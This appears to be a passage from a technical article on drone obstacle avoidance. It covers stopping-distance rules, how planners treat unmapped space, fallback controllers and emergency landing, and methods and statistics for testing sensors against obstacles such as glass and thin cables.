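The same limits apply when the drone has detected nothing. If its sensors reach 20 m and the way looks clear, there may still be a wall at 21 m. The drone cannot brake in time to avoid anything closer than its stopping distance, so that whole distance must already be clear. It should therefore fly slowly enough to stop within the space it has confirmed is clear.

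Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, who studied fast robot navigation at MIT, write that a planner that looks only a short way ahead must likewise choose paths that keep the drone free of collisions indefinitely. Designers often ensure this by keeping an emergency stop available throughout the flight. Fixed-wing drones can't stop in the air, but they can circle instead.

Designers should subtract the drone's own radius and its position error from *D*, and check what the sensors cover during braking. To brake at 5 m/s², a multirotor must lean back by about 27 degrees, so a fixed forward camera that sees 25 degrees above and below its centre line no longer covers the space straight ahead. *FLAP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for planning flights without a stored map, criticises earlier planners for ignoring this tilt.

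### Space the sensors have not covered

An occupancy map always contains unknown cells, such as those behind a wall or above the camera's view. An optimistic planner treats them as free, and a pessimistic planner treats them as occupied.

*An Open-Source System for Vision-Based Micro-Aerial Vehicle Mapping, Planning, and Flight* (2018) calls the optimistic approach "inherently unsafe". The approach works well in open surroundings, where most unknown space is free, but gets riskier as obstacles become denser and the sensor's view narrower. The 2018 system therefore always plans to stop in known free space. The one exception is a sphere slightly larger than the drone, where the system treats unknown cells as free. Without this exception, a drone with only a forward camera would start its flight surrounded by cells treated as solid.

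A pessimistic planner is safer but slower. *RAPTOR* (2020), a paper on planning fast quadrotor flight, calls the resulting motion conservative. Zhang and colleagues add that a drone with a pessimistic planner can get stuck in a dead end, because the only way out may lead through unknown cells.

A drone can plan two paths at once. The planner in *FASTER* (2019) may route the drone through unknown space, but it always keeps a second path that lies entirely in known free space and ends in a stop. If the first path is blocked, the drone takes the second. A drone using FASTER reached 3.6 m/s in cluttered surroundings it had never mapped.

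Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs*, used the same principle to fly at more than 20 m/s. Their small drone, SUPER, plans both paths every tenth of a second and carries a lidar with a range of up to 70 m, according to HKU Bulletin's *With Flying Colours*. Its motors can produce more than five times its weight in thrust, so it can brake much harder than a typical delivery drone. Ren and colleagues report that their planner failed 35.9 times less often than the methods they compared it with. The speed came largely from longer sensing range and harder braking, so a heavier drone with a 6 m stereo pair can't match it just by changing its planner.

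Neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic treatment of unknown space protects a drone from clean glass, because laser light can pass through the pane and the map may then mark it as free rather than unknown. Suppose each ray that crosses a cell counts as a reading with a 40% probability that the cell is occupied. Starting from even odds, each crossing subtracts about 0.41 from the cell's log-odds. After ten crossings, which take one second at ten updates a second, the total is about −4.1, or a probability of 1.7%. Both kinds of planner will then treat the cell as free, and the backup path may lead through it.

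These readings also make the error hard to correct. If an ultrasound sensor then reports the pane with a probability of 90%, it adds 2.2 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to only about 14%. The drone needs a second ultrasound reading to get above 50%, and it may not have time for one. A designer can keep the log-odds from falling below −2, however many laser readings report the cell as free. One ultrasound reading then raises the probability to 55%, but a single false echo can also block a clear path.

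The word "confirmed" in the speed rule therefore has to depend on the type of obstacle, because a laser can rule out a brick wall but not a pane of glass. Wherever there might be glass, the drone would have to fly at no more than 2 m/s, the limit when it relies on ultrasound. That would be far too slow for a whole delivery but is reasonable for the last few metres beside a house.

### Slowing, hovering, climbing and turning back

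| Fallback behaviour | What it needs | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A speed measurement, and battery for a longer flight | Another aircraft is approaching |
| Hover | A reliable position, and battery while it waits | The drone has lost its position and drifts |
| Climb | A view of the space overhead | A wire or branch is above the drone |
| Retrace the path | An accurate record of the path, and battery for the return | The position has drifted, or something has moved into the path |
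| Land | A view of the ground | The drone is above a road, people or water |
| Parachute | Enough height for it to open | Wind carries the drone onto a road |

Slowing down is usually the best first response because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time. It also uses more of the battery because the flight takes longer. A drone 2 km from home needs 125 seconds to return at 16 m/s but 500 seconds at 4 m/s. An operator who plans a slow return has to calculate the battery reserve at that speed.

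Hovering gives the software or a pilot time to work out what is wrong, but it only works if the drone knows where it is. Skydio says its X10 switches to Attitude Mode when it loses both GPS and visual navigation. In this mode, the drone holds its height by air pressure but drifts sideways, with no obstacle avoidance. To recover visual navigation, Skydio advises pilots to descend below about 60 feet (18 m), where the cameras can pick out more detail on the ground, although trees and telephone wires are also found at that height.

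Climbing clears most ground obstacles and is a common part of returning home. Skydio says its X10 by default rises to 200 feet (61 m) above its launch point and then flies back at 16 m/s. Climbing makes sense over open ground, but a drone in a garden may have a cable above it, as Amazon's drone did in Huntington Woods.

Zhang and colleagues explain that overhead space is difficult because a drone can turn to see what is beside it, but not what is above it. If its camera sees 25 degrees above the horizontal, it must be about 21 m away from a wire to see it 10 m overhead, and few gardens have that much room. Their planner makes the drone look at unknown space before entering it, and times the look so that the drone doesn't have to brake at the edge of that space. In one simulation, a drone took off from the ground beneath a dense grid of metal pipes and found its way to a point above them.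 The method still needs a sensor and a viewpoint from which it can see the obstacle, so a delivery drone that climbs out of gardens should have a sensor facing up.

An advantage of retracing the path is that the drone has just flown through that space, which confirms that it is free of obstacles, even glass. If the drone has to leave a garden when its cameras can't be trusted, going back up along its line of descent is probably safer than any path planned from the camera images. On the X10, this option is called Backtrack and is off by default. If the drone can't backtrack, it climbs and flies over the obstacles instead.

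To retrace its path, a drone needs an accurate estimate of its position. Skydio warns that its R10 indoor drone may drift while backtracking through large or featureless spaces and fail to get home. If the position error is 1% of the distance flown, it reaches 3 m after 300 m, which is more than the gap between many wires and the houses they serve.

### Landing away from roads

A drone that looks only for a flat surface may choose a road. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) found that earlier methods often selected flat roofs, roads or grass, and that some studies even counted roads as safe. When a Skydio X10 has too little battery to continue, it searches for a clear, flat place to land. Skydio's description of this search doesn't mention roads.

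Guerin and colleagues studied a hypothetical 7 kg drone that carries defibrillators across a city at an altitude of about 120 m. They rated the severity of possible outcomes from 1 (no effect) to 5 (several deaths). Hitting a parked car scored 2, a building or power line 3, and a person 4. Only a traffic accident scored 5.

Without a parachute, the drone would reach the ground at 48.5 m/s with 8.2 kJ of energy. If a parachute slowed it to 5 m/s, it would have about 88 J, roughly 1% of that. The team judged that this would lower the severity of hitting a person from 4 to 2. The severity of a traffic accident stays at 5, because even a drone that lands gently on a busy road can cause a fatal collision. A drone under a parachute also drifts with the wind. Descending from 120 m at 5 m/s takes 24 seconds, and a 5 m/s wind would carry it 120 m sideways in that time, perhaps across several streets.

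The team therefore proposed four responses, ordered by how much the drone can still do:

1. If the drone briefly loses an outside service, it hovers.
2. If it loses communication for good, or has a fault but can still navigate, it returns to base.
3. If it can't navigate but can still control its path, it makes an emergency landing.
4. If it can't continue or land safely, it stops its motors and opens a parachute.

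The emergency landing works much like the 2022 system described earlier, in which a monitor checks each landing spot that a trained network proposes. If the monitor rejects a spot, a decision module requests another, or ends the flight if there is no time to try again. Regulators had no category for such a system, so the team also drafted requirements. For example, the landing spot must be far enough from roads to allow for parachute drift, and any function that relies on machine learning must have a monitor to qualify for more than the lowest level of assurance.

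The monitor uses an early form of the dropout check that added almost no safety in the 2022 study. It accepts a pixel only if the average road score plus three standard deviations is at most 0.125, the score that random guessing among the network's eight classes would give. A pixel with an average of 0.05 passes if its standard deviation is 0.02, for a total of 0.11, but fails if its standard deviation is 0.03, for a total of 0.14.

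Guerin and colleagues showed results for only two images and measured no miss rate, so these tests gave only a first impression. On an image taken at sunset, the network clearly failed. The monitor flagged much of the road that the network had overlooked, but they report that it also missed many areas with roads. Checking one patch took up to 5 seconds on a workstation graphics card, and a drone drifting at 5 m/s would move 25 m in that time.

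The hazard ranking is more useful than this version of the monitor. A stored map could help keep the drone off roads, since roads rarely move, and the team suggests combining public databases with trained networks. But the team designed emergency landing mainly for drones that have lost their position, and those drones would have the most trouble using a map.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

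The software that caused the problem may be unable to start the fallback. A common solution, often called a simplex architecture, uses two controllers and a decision module. The complex controller, which may contain trained networks, flies the drone in normal conditions. The simple controller can do only a few things, such as brake and hold position, and engineers keep it small enough to check thoroughly. The decision module passes on the complex controller's commands until a trigger causes it to switch to the simple one.

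Rahman and colleagues say that a runtime monitor could trigger a transfer of control, possibly to a human operator. But people are slow to respond, and if a pilot takes two seconds to notice a problem on a video link, a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 30 m before it starts to brake. Pilots can contribute more once the drone is hovering safely, by deciding what it should do next.

The speed rule can trigger a switch to the simple controller without the drone having to recognise anything. Before each command, the decision module calculates whether the drone could still stop within confirmed free space after carrying it out. If it couldn't, the simple controller brakes immediately. This protects against an overconfident planner or a fault that shortens the sensors' range, but not against a wrong map. If both controllers use a map that marks a glass pane as free space, switching between them won't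 prevent a collision. The simple controller should therefore have at least one sensor of its own, or keep the drone within space it has already flown through.

The designer also needs a rule for when the drone returns to its normal controller. If it returns as soon as the alarm stops, it may switch abruptly back and forth between the two controllers, but if it never returns, every false alarm ends the flight.

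Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, gave an early demonstration that a fallback can be as mild as navigating more cautiously. Their vision-guided robot used a neural network to navigate 50% faster than a cautious baseline in familiar surroundings. When the surroundings were unfamiliar, it went back to the baseline and collected data for further training.

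With this design, a false alarm slows the robot only a little. If the robot drops to the baseline speed for a tenth of its route, it is still 43% faster overall than the baseline. An operator can therefore set a much more sensitive alarm threshold than for a drone that lands at every alarm. But the design depends on the baseline being safe in places the robot has never seen, and glass and thin wires make that difficult.

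Current products mostly switch for other reasons. The table summarises the X10's responses, based on its online documentation and Skydio's *Drone as First Responder RPIC Reference Card*, a one-page guide for pilots of emergency-response drones.

| Problem | What the X10 does |
|---|---|
| It loses GPS | Continues with visual navigation |
| It loses visual navigation | Continues with GPS |
| It loses both | Drifts and begins an emergency landing |
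| It loses its radio connection | Hovers, then returns or lands, depending on the settings |
| The battery is too low to continue | Lands near where it is |
| It detects strong wind or ice | Warns the pilot |

These triggers concern the drone's position, connection, power and weather. None of them is an unfamiliar object ahead.

The emergency landing after the loss of both navigation systems is a weak fallback, though there may be no better one. A pilot with a hand controller has 5 seconds to take over. If the pilot is flying from Skydio's remote software, the landing starts at once and the pilot can't steer. Zephyr's *Skydio X10* lists a top descent speed of 4 m/s. Even at that speed, descending from 60 m takes 15 seconds, so a drone drifting at 3 m/s would land 45 m away without avoiding any obstacles on the way.

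Skydio's *Emergency Procedures* (2024) states that collision avoidance remains fully active when the pilot orders the drone home. This is more reassuring after a lost connection than when the pilot orders the return because the cameras are dirty or the light is fading, since collision avoidance uses those cameras.

Wingtra lets an obstacle trigger the fallback. If the radar on its survey drone predicts a collision in cruise, the drone moves about 15 m forward while it slows, climbs about 30 m and flies home. It tries to avoid any further obstacles on the way, and lands on the spot if it finds no safe path. The drone doesn't control its position during the climb, so wind can push it sideways. Wingtra is still adjusting the manoeuvre, and in the test version it works only if the operator has chosen a direct return home. A 30 m climb suits a crane or a mast but would be a poor choice below a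 power line, which the radar will probably not detect.

### Planning the escape before the alarm

A fixed fallback can lead the drone into a new danger, such as a roof with people on it. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that chooses a safer destination using AI models that interpret images and text. These models take seconds to run, so FORTRESS runs them during normal flight, before a fallback is needed.

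A vision-language model marks possible landing spots in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs, and the drone stores the coordinates. Another model lists general hazards, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". After an alarm, faster software checks descriptions of the objects near each possible position against this list. A planner then searches for a path to a stored spot that avoids hazards and solid obstacles. Because the software compares meanings, it can flag a person on a ladder even if it treats a person or a ladder alone as safe.

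On the drone's small onboard computer, FORTRESS's advance queries took about 4 to 16 seconds each. After the alarm, a hazard check took 0.011 seconds on average and the planner took 1.28 seconds. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 19 m while the planner runs, so it has to start braking before the plan is ready. FORTRESS can therefore choose where the drone goes after an alarm, but it can't replace the emergency stop.

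In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS found a safe plan for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. The failures occurred when every roof had a hazard on it. A comparison method that ignored what objects were led the drone toward a rooftop party and a fire engine, while one that kept 4 m from every detected object often found no path. The team also demonstrated the system on a real quadrotor, which landed on a roof garden and avoided roofs with a fire, construction work and parked vehicles. The quadrotor got its position from motion-capture cameras, which delivery drones will not have.

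The hazard check's accuracy depends heavily on which model compares the texts. On descriptions of hazards for boats, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, which is the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe descriptions accepted. On real data from a walking robot, the same model scored 0.73 and caught only 59% of hazards, while another model scored 0.90.

Ganai and colleagues assume that a monitor has already raised the alarm. Their hazard check also covers only objects that a detector has found. On the real drone, they used OWLv2 as the detector, which found about a quarter of the objects in the aerial test described earlier.

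### Collisions without an alarm

The drone that flies into clean glass in a courtyard gets no warning from its sensors or monitor, so none of these fallbacks starts. The designer can still limit the damage. The table shows the energy of a 7 kg drone and its average deceleration if padding or a flexible guard stops it over 5 cm.

| Speed at impact | Energy | Average deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 788 J | 230 g |
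| 5 m/s | 88 J | 25 g |
| 2 m/s | 14 J | 4 g |

Padding is therefore realistic protection at 2 m/s but useless at cruising speed. Halving the drone's mass also helps, but it only halves the kinetic energy, while halving the speed cuts it to a quarter.

The easiest measure is to set a low speed limit near structures, even when the path looks clear. Flying the last 20 m to a house at 2 m/s instead of 5 m/s adds 6 seconds to the approach. The software can apply the limit from the stored map, which shows buildings even if it doesn't show their windows.

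Propeller guards keep the blades away from flat surfaces such as walls and glass. They are less reliable against cables, which can slip over an open ring or snag on it. A full cage covers more directions, but its weight and air resistance shorten the flight, and its bars may block the sensors. Spare motors are also useful, although only one of the two MK30s that struck cables came down under control.

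A drone that can sense contact can use its first collision as a warning. Even at 2 m/s, the padded impact slows the drone at about 40 m/s², eight times the rate of normal braking, so an ordinary motion sensor can detect it. The drone should then back away along the path it has just flown and mark the point of contact as occupied, whatever the laser readings show, because it may otherwise fly into the same pane again.

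This response has to work without good navigation for a few seconds. Skydio warns that an unexpected collision can degrade the R10's visual navigation, which may leave the drone in Attitude Mode. If the R10 ends up on its back, Turtle Mode can turn it over, provided the area around it is clear. Contact alone should not stop the motors in the air, because a false contact signal would then shut them off in flight, as the false landing signals did at Pendleton.

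Finally, the operator can protect the rest of the fleet by automatically holding all departures when a drone disappears in flight. This would have prevented the second collision at Tolleson. The operator can reopen routes elsewhere once the cause is known to be an obstacle, but the whole fleet should stay grounded if the cause might be a software fault.

Some of these holds will be false alarms. If a fleet makes 6,000 flights a day and one in 2,000 loses contact for a harmless reason, departures will stop three times a day, for a total of 15 minutes if each hold lasts five. Drones already in the air are harder to deal with, because ordering them all to land at once could put some of them on roads. They should keep flying or return by routes that avoid the place where the first drone lost contact.

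## Testing the sensor suite against obstacles nobody listed

At 2 m/s, the hypothetical delivery drone needs 1 m to stop, so it will hit a window if its ultrasound sensor detects glass only from 50 cm. Every speed limit depends on a detection distance like this, and someone has to measure it. Testers can only put up obstacles they have thought of, though, and the drone will meet others. A sensible test programme deals with both problems in this order:

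1. Describe the operating domain.
2. List obstacles by physical property.
3. Test each sensor alone.
4. Test the sensors together.
5. Test types of object that the developers have never used.
6. Fly the complete drone.
7. Count surprises in service.

### Listing properties instead of names

The operating domain should include the drone's flight modes, because some of them switch obstacle avoidance off. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) notes that the Skydio X2D has no avoidance in night mode, which it can enter without the pilot selecting it, and that the Lumenier Nighthawk V3 has none at its top speed. Daytime tests at moderate speed give no evidence about either mode.

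Testers can work from a shorter list if they describe obstacles by their properties instead of their names. A list of names has no natural end, and two objects with the same name can look completely different to a sensor. Testers can buy most of the objects that are hard to detect in a hardware shop.

| Property | Easy case | Hard case | Test object for the hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Wall | A few millimetres | Thin cable |
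| Transparency | Opaque | Clear | Window pane |
| Colour | Pale | Black | Black cloth |
| Pattern | Irregular | Plain or repeated | Painted board, fencing |
| Emissivity | About 0.95 | About 0.1 | Polished aluminium |
| Radar reflection | Strong | Weak | Thin plastic sheet |

Six properties with two possible values each give 64 combinations. Testers don't need all of them, since six well-chosen combinations include every pair of values and 12 include every set of three. Covering the sets of three is worth the extra effort because the thin black cloth that could defeat four sensors at once is plain, dark and nearly transparent to radar, and a test of pairs might never combine all three. Some combinations don't exist, such as a pane that is both clear and black, so testers need to adjust the set when they choose real objects.

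### Testing the sensors on the ground

For the first measurements, testers can put one sensor on a trolley and roll it toward the object from beyond the sensor's stated range. They repeat the run without the object, then with the object tilted by 20 and 45 degrees. The detection distance is the distance from the object at which the recordings with and without it start to differ by more than the noise. If they never do, a test flight that relies on that sensor would break the drone without teaching testers anything new.

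Next, the team mounts all the sensors on the drone and records from them simultaneously. The motors run during recording because propeller noise affects ultrasound and vibration blurs images. The team can measure the joint miss rate directly from these recordings.

The software should also be tested on the computer the drone will carry. DroneXL's *This Radar System Could Finally Stop Drones From Hitting Power Lines* (2026) describes a power-line radar whose software runs live on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. If a program takes 0.1 seconds on a workstation but 0.5 seconds on the drone's computer, a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 6 m farther before it reacts.

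### Keeping some objects from the developers

A separate test team can imitate an unlisted obstacle by choosing some types of object, keeping them out of the training data and the threshold settings, and not telling the developers which types it chose. The team should also withhold related objects, because a crane isn't very unfamiliar to a detector trained on thousands of lattice pylons, even if the training data included no cranes.

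The number of types matters more here than the number of flights. If the drone detects all four withheld types, it could still miss up to 53% of new types, at 95% confidence. If it detects all of 20 withheld types, that limit falls to 14%. Both figures assume that the withheld types are a random sample of what the drone will meet. Types chosen by people in an office are probably not a random sample.

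Withheld objects also have to be replaced. Once the developers have seen and fixed a failure on garden netting, netting is a known obstacle, and the test team needs a different object for the next version.

### What the DECISIVE tests measured

Public results from whole-drone tests are scarce. One large set comes from DECISIVE, a project at the University of Massachusetts Lowell for the US Army. The team used 20 test methods to run over 230 tests of eight small drones, covering areas such as communications, navigation and obstacle avoidance.

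The avoidance test in the *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a wall, a chain-link fence, a plastic mesh or a door as the obstacle. The fence and mesh panels measure 1.5 by 1.5 m. The drone starts at least 1.5 m away and approaches head-on, sideways from the left and right, and at 45 degrees from each side. For doors, it flies only head-on, with the door closed, half open or fully open. Each test has five flights.

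Testers record whether the drone avoided the obstacle, detected it but still hit it, or never detected it. From these records they can tell a failure to respond from a failure to detect, but they can't tell whether an undetected obstacle was missed by the sensors or picked up by the sensors and not recognized by the software.

Norton and colleagues published no avoidance results for any of the eight drones. They explain that several had no reliable avoidance indoors and that a failed test could have destroyed the drones. The same chapter's results by material come from a different test, in which the team deliberately flew three drones with cages or propeller guards into the obstacles. The table shows how often each drone could continue, or take off again, without help.

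| Obstacle | Cleo Dronut X1P (prototype) | Flyability Elios 2 | Vantage Vesper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 20 of 25 flights | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 |
| Chain-link fence | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 16 of 18 |
| Mesh | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 13 of 17 |
| Door | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

The team cancelled another 30 Vesper flights to protect the drone. Hitting the wall was much harder on the Vesper than hitting the fence or the mesh, which give way on impact. But the handbook describes fences and meshes as much harder to perceive than walls and doors. Reading this table as a test of avoidance would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which obstacles are dangerous.

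The results also date from 2022 or earlier, and Norton and colleagues warn that later updates may have changed the drones' performance. *Test Methodologies for Collision Tolerance, Navigation, and Trajectory-Following Capabilities* (Meriaux and Jerath, 2025) is more recent but reports on the same project. According to the paper, none of the seven drones it covers could navigate by itself without GPS, so one expert pilot flew them. Two of the seven hit obstacles so often in tight spaces that the team left out those tests.

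Even if its results were complete, the method would apply mainly to slow indoor flight. The recommended speed for piloted drones is about 0.5 m/s, and at that speed the hypothetical delivery drone would stop in 18 cm.

### Newer flight tests

The second phase of DECISIVE moved outdoors. *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) reports over 100 tests of the same eight drones. The dated results are from 2023. None of the nine test methods measures how well a drone avoids obstacles made of different materials. The closest one sends a drone through gaps 1, 2 and 3 m wide, three times each. The Parrot ANAFI USA and the Skydio X2D completed all nine flights without touching anything. The Elios 2 also completed all nine but had four collisions, which its cage is designed to absorb. An operator commanded these flights, so the results depend on the operator's skill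 as well as the drone's sensors.

In the same tests, the X2D's automatic return home had an error of 2 m with GPS and 41 m with visual navigation. A drone with an error as large as 41 m can't safely retrace its path out of a garden as a fallback.

Some research teams have tested complete drones against thin obstacles. In *Towards autonomous photogrammetric forest inventory using a lightweight under-canopy robotic drone* (2025), a drone completed all seven flights in a moderately dense forest and eight of nine in a denser one, where it hit a thin, low branch on the remaining flight. The researchers also report that the drone made emergency stops in both forests because it detected thin, dry spruce branches late. These stops show that the drone had little margin for error even on flights that counted as successes.

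In *Acetrans* (2025), a drone carrying a suspended load detected a 4 mm rope across its path and flew over it. This is encouraging, but a miss rate can't be calculated from a single demonstration.

Standard test methods also exist, though they leave many decisions to the user. *Standard Test Methods for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (NIST, 2021) describes an event where NIST, the US standards institute, validated 20 methods for testing drones and their pilots. Commercial UAV Expo's *Utilizing NIST Standard Test Methods in Obstructed and Confined Environments (Levels 4-5)* lists demonstrations for September 2026, with one level for obstructed outdoor flight and another for confined indoor flight. A drone test method that ASTM last updated in October 2025 can also cover autonomous behaviour, but each group of users sets its own pass mark. A supplier claiming to have passed such a test should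 therefore state the pass mark, the obstacle and the speed.

### What simulation can and cannot test

Simulated crashes don't damage real drones, so simulation is a good way to look for response failures. Engineers can delay a detection by 0.2 seconds, add a gust or drop some camera frames, then repeat the flight thousands of times to see which conditions make the drone stop too late.

Simulated tests need to be repeated. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* explains that the same test can pass in one run and fail in another, because the sensors, the planner and the simulator all contain some randomness. A drone that fails one run in ten still has a 59% chance of passing five in a row. The study requires the drone to keep a safe distance as well as avoid a crash, so a run in which it misses a wall by a few centimetres doesn't count as safe.

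A simulator is much less useful for finding sensor misses, because it contains only the physics its programmers put in. If they leave out the property that causes a real miss, the simulated drone passes a test that the real one would fail. A simple lidar model, for example, follows each ray to the first surface and returns that distance. It treats a window like any other surface, so the simulated drone stops for clean glass every time. A simple thermal model gives every object an emissivity of 1, so the warm metal housing that vanished from the real thermal image would appear 18 °C warmer than its background.

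Better models can include reflections and emissivity, but someone still has to enter the right values for each material. The team can check the simulator by rebuilding the trolley tests in it. If the real lidar loses a tilted pane in 60% of runs and the simulated lidar never does, the team shouldn't use that simulator's results as evidence about glass.

Engineers can still use the measured misses to improve the simulation. They can delete the pane from the simulated lidar data in 60% of runs and see whether ultrasound, a low speed limit or a padded frame prevents serious damage. This tests how the drone responds to a miss that has already been measured, but it can't reveal a new one.

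### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a drone meets 300 obstacles in tests and misses none. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of 300 independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. When there are many trials and no misses, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

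| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The DECISIVE method flies a drone at a fence five times. Five flights without a collision are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a drone that hits the fence almost half the time. They can expose a very bad drone, but can't distinguish a fairly good one from an excellent one. With 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% if there are no failures and 1.6% if there is one.

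The 1% bound applies only to the mix of obstacles in the test. If 30 of the 300 trials involve glass, a drone that never misses a wall but misses 5% of glass panes has a 21% chance of detecting every obstacle. If an operator then uses it to inspect glass buildings, where 80% of the obstacles are panes, its miss rate will be 4%.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the team approaches each of 30 panes ten times, and each pane is either always detected or always missed. The 300 flights then give only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Repeated approaches to one pane help measure random variation, but a new pane on another day usually adds more information, so testers who have to choose should spend the money on more panes.

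The software must also stay the same throughout the test. If the drone misses an obstacle on flight 200 and the developers change the detector, the first 199 flights tested the old version. The team has to start counting again, preferably with new objects, since the change may help the detector only with the object it missed.

### Estimating how many obstacle types are still to come

A clean record on known obstacles doesn't show how often the drone will meet a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate, a method from statistics, uses the types that have turned up exactly once:

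chance that the next encounter is a new type ≈ number of types seen once / number of encounters

If 12 obstacle types appeared exactly once in 1,000 encounters, the estimated chance that the next encounter involves a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This works because, if we remove one encounter at random, its type is missing from the other 999 only if it was one of those 12. Chance could easily have made that count six higher or lower, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2%.

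A drone that meets a new type of obstacle won't necessarily hit it. If 1.2% of encounters involve new types, and tests with withheld objects suggest that the drone misses 20% of them, about 0.24% of encounters would end in a miss of this kind (1.2% × 20%). The 20% figure is usually less certain than the 1.2% because it comes from a small and possibly unrepresentative set of objects.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent, that their mix stays the same and that someone records all of them. Service data break these assumptions in several ways:

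- **Repeated routes.** A fleet that passes the same odd balloon 40 times has met one object, but the log contains 40 encounters and the balloon no longer counts as a type seen once. Operators should count each object at each site once.
- **New places.** An estimate from suburban Texas in July doesn't apply to Michigan in November. A new city or season needs its own count, and until that count is large enough, the operator should expect more surprises.
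- **Missing records.** A drone doesn't log an obstacle that it failed to detect and happened to fly past. These are the encounters the operator most needs, and only a second source, such as a review of stored video or a survey of the route, can supply them.
- **Changing definitions.** If one analyst records "crane" and another records "tower crane" and "mobile crane", they will get different numbers of types. The team should fix its categories by property before it starts counting.

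The count is still worth keeping, mainly for its trend. If obstacle types seen only once fall from 12 to 3 per 1,000 encounters on the same routes, new types are probably becoming rare there. If the figure stays at 12, the obstacle list is still far from complete, even if no drone has crashed.

### The four kinds of scenario in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means avoiding harm that can occur even when nothing has broken. Other standards cover faults, such as a lidar that stops working. If a lidar measures the distance to the garden behind a window and misses the window, it is working as designed, but the design can't handle glass.

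The standard divides scenarios by whether the maker knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Applied to a drone, the four groups look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A brick wall that the drone has avoided in every test | A clean window that the lidar misses |
| Unknown | A new sculpture that the occupancy map would include | A new kind of obstacle that every sensor would miss |

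Makers reduce the known unsafe group by adding a sensor, lowering the speed or removing the situation from the operating domain. To reduce the unknown unsafe group, they first have to find the scenarios in it, through tests with withheld objects, varied flights and service records. Many of the scenarios they find will turn out to be safe, but the team can't know which ones are without examining them.

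The groups suit drones well, and so does the standard's attention to foreseeable misuse, such as a pilot who switches avoidance off after too many false stops. Other parts need more adjustment. A car meets most of its obstacles on or beside a road and can usually stop there. A drone also has to detect obstacles above and below it, and it can't stay stopped in the air once its battery runs low, so each drone scenario has to include where the drone can land.

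The standard also doesn't set a universal number of trials or an acceptable miss rate. Car and drone makers have to choose and justify those figures.

### A worked test plan

The hypothetical delivery drone now has an ultrasound sensor and a thermal camera as well as its stereo pair and colour camera. It brakes when any of the four reports an obstacle ahead. The maker wants to know whether the drone will brake for glass, a wire and a low-emissivity sheet near a house, at noon and in the evening.

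The evening session starts when the thermal contrast between the wire and the hedge behind it drops below 0.5 °C. This works better than a fixed start time because the time of thermal crossover varies with the weather.

A flight passes if the drone stops at least 0.5 m from the obstacle. At 2 m/s it needs 1 m to stop, so it must detect the glass from at least 1.5 m away. At 4 m/s it needs 2.8 m, so it must detect the other two obstacles from at least 3.3 m away.

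| Obstacle | Speed | Detection distance needed | Likely to detect it at noon | Likely to detect it in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, upright glass pane without a frame | 2 m/s | 1.5 m | Ultrasound | Ultrasound |
| Level black cable, 8 mm thick | 4 m/s | 3.3 m | Thermal and colour cameras | Perhaps none |
| Polished aluminium sheet, top leaning 20° toward the drone | 4 m/s | 3.3 m | Thermal camera | Perhaps none |

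The sheet's thermal contrast with the hedge depends on the time of day. Its emissivity is 0.1, and because it leans toward the drone, it reflects the lawn. Suppose that at noon the sheet is 10 °C warmer than the hedge and the lawn is 5 °C warmer. The contrast is then (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 5) = 5.5 °C. If the sheet is 2 °C colder than the hedge in the evening and the lawn is the same temperature as the hedge, the contrast is only −0.2 °C. The hedge's leaves may differ from one another by more than that.

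Testers roll the drone on a trolley toward each obstacle ten times at each time of day, and ten times with the obstacle removed, for a total of 120 runs. If no sensor's data differ between the evening runs with and without the cable, the team cancels evening flights and records the case as a known unsafe scenario. If ultrasound doesn't detect the glass until the drone is 1 m away, the drone's speed limit near windows has to drop from 2 m/s to 1.2 m/s to keep the 0.5 m margin.

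The DECISIVE team avoided these tests partly because a failure could destroy a drone. An external tracking system can reduce that risk by sending a stop command when the drone is 1.2 m from the glass, or 3 m from the cable or sheet. If the drone responds to the command as fast as it reacts to obstacles it detects itself, it stops 20 cm short, and the testers record a failure. They should first test the command with an empty frame in place of the obstacle.

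The team makes 59 flights for each obstacle at each time of day, 354 in total, and changes the angle, height and background between flights. It also uses several panes, cables and sheets. Another 118 flights, mixed in at random, have an empty frame, because a drone that stops for everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The team clears the occupancy map before each flight so that it doesn't still contain the obstacle from the previous one.

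If each flight takes three minutes and the low evening contrast lasts an hour, the team can make 20 flights in an evening, so the 236 evening flights would take 12 evenings. This is inconvenient, but the weather would vary more over 12 evenings than in one long session.

**Objects from outside the team.** After the developers finish their changes, someone outside the team chooses and hangs up a few obstacles, such as garden netting or a strip curtain. A few objects can't establish the miss rate for all unlisted obstacles, but a single failure shows that the property list has a gap.

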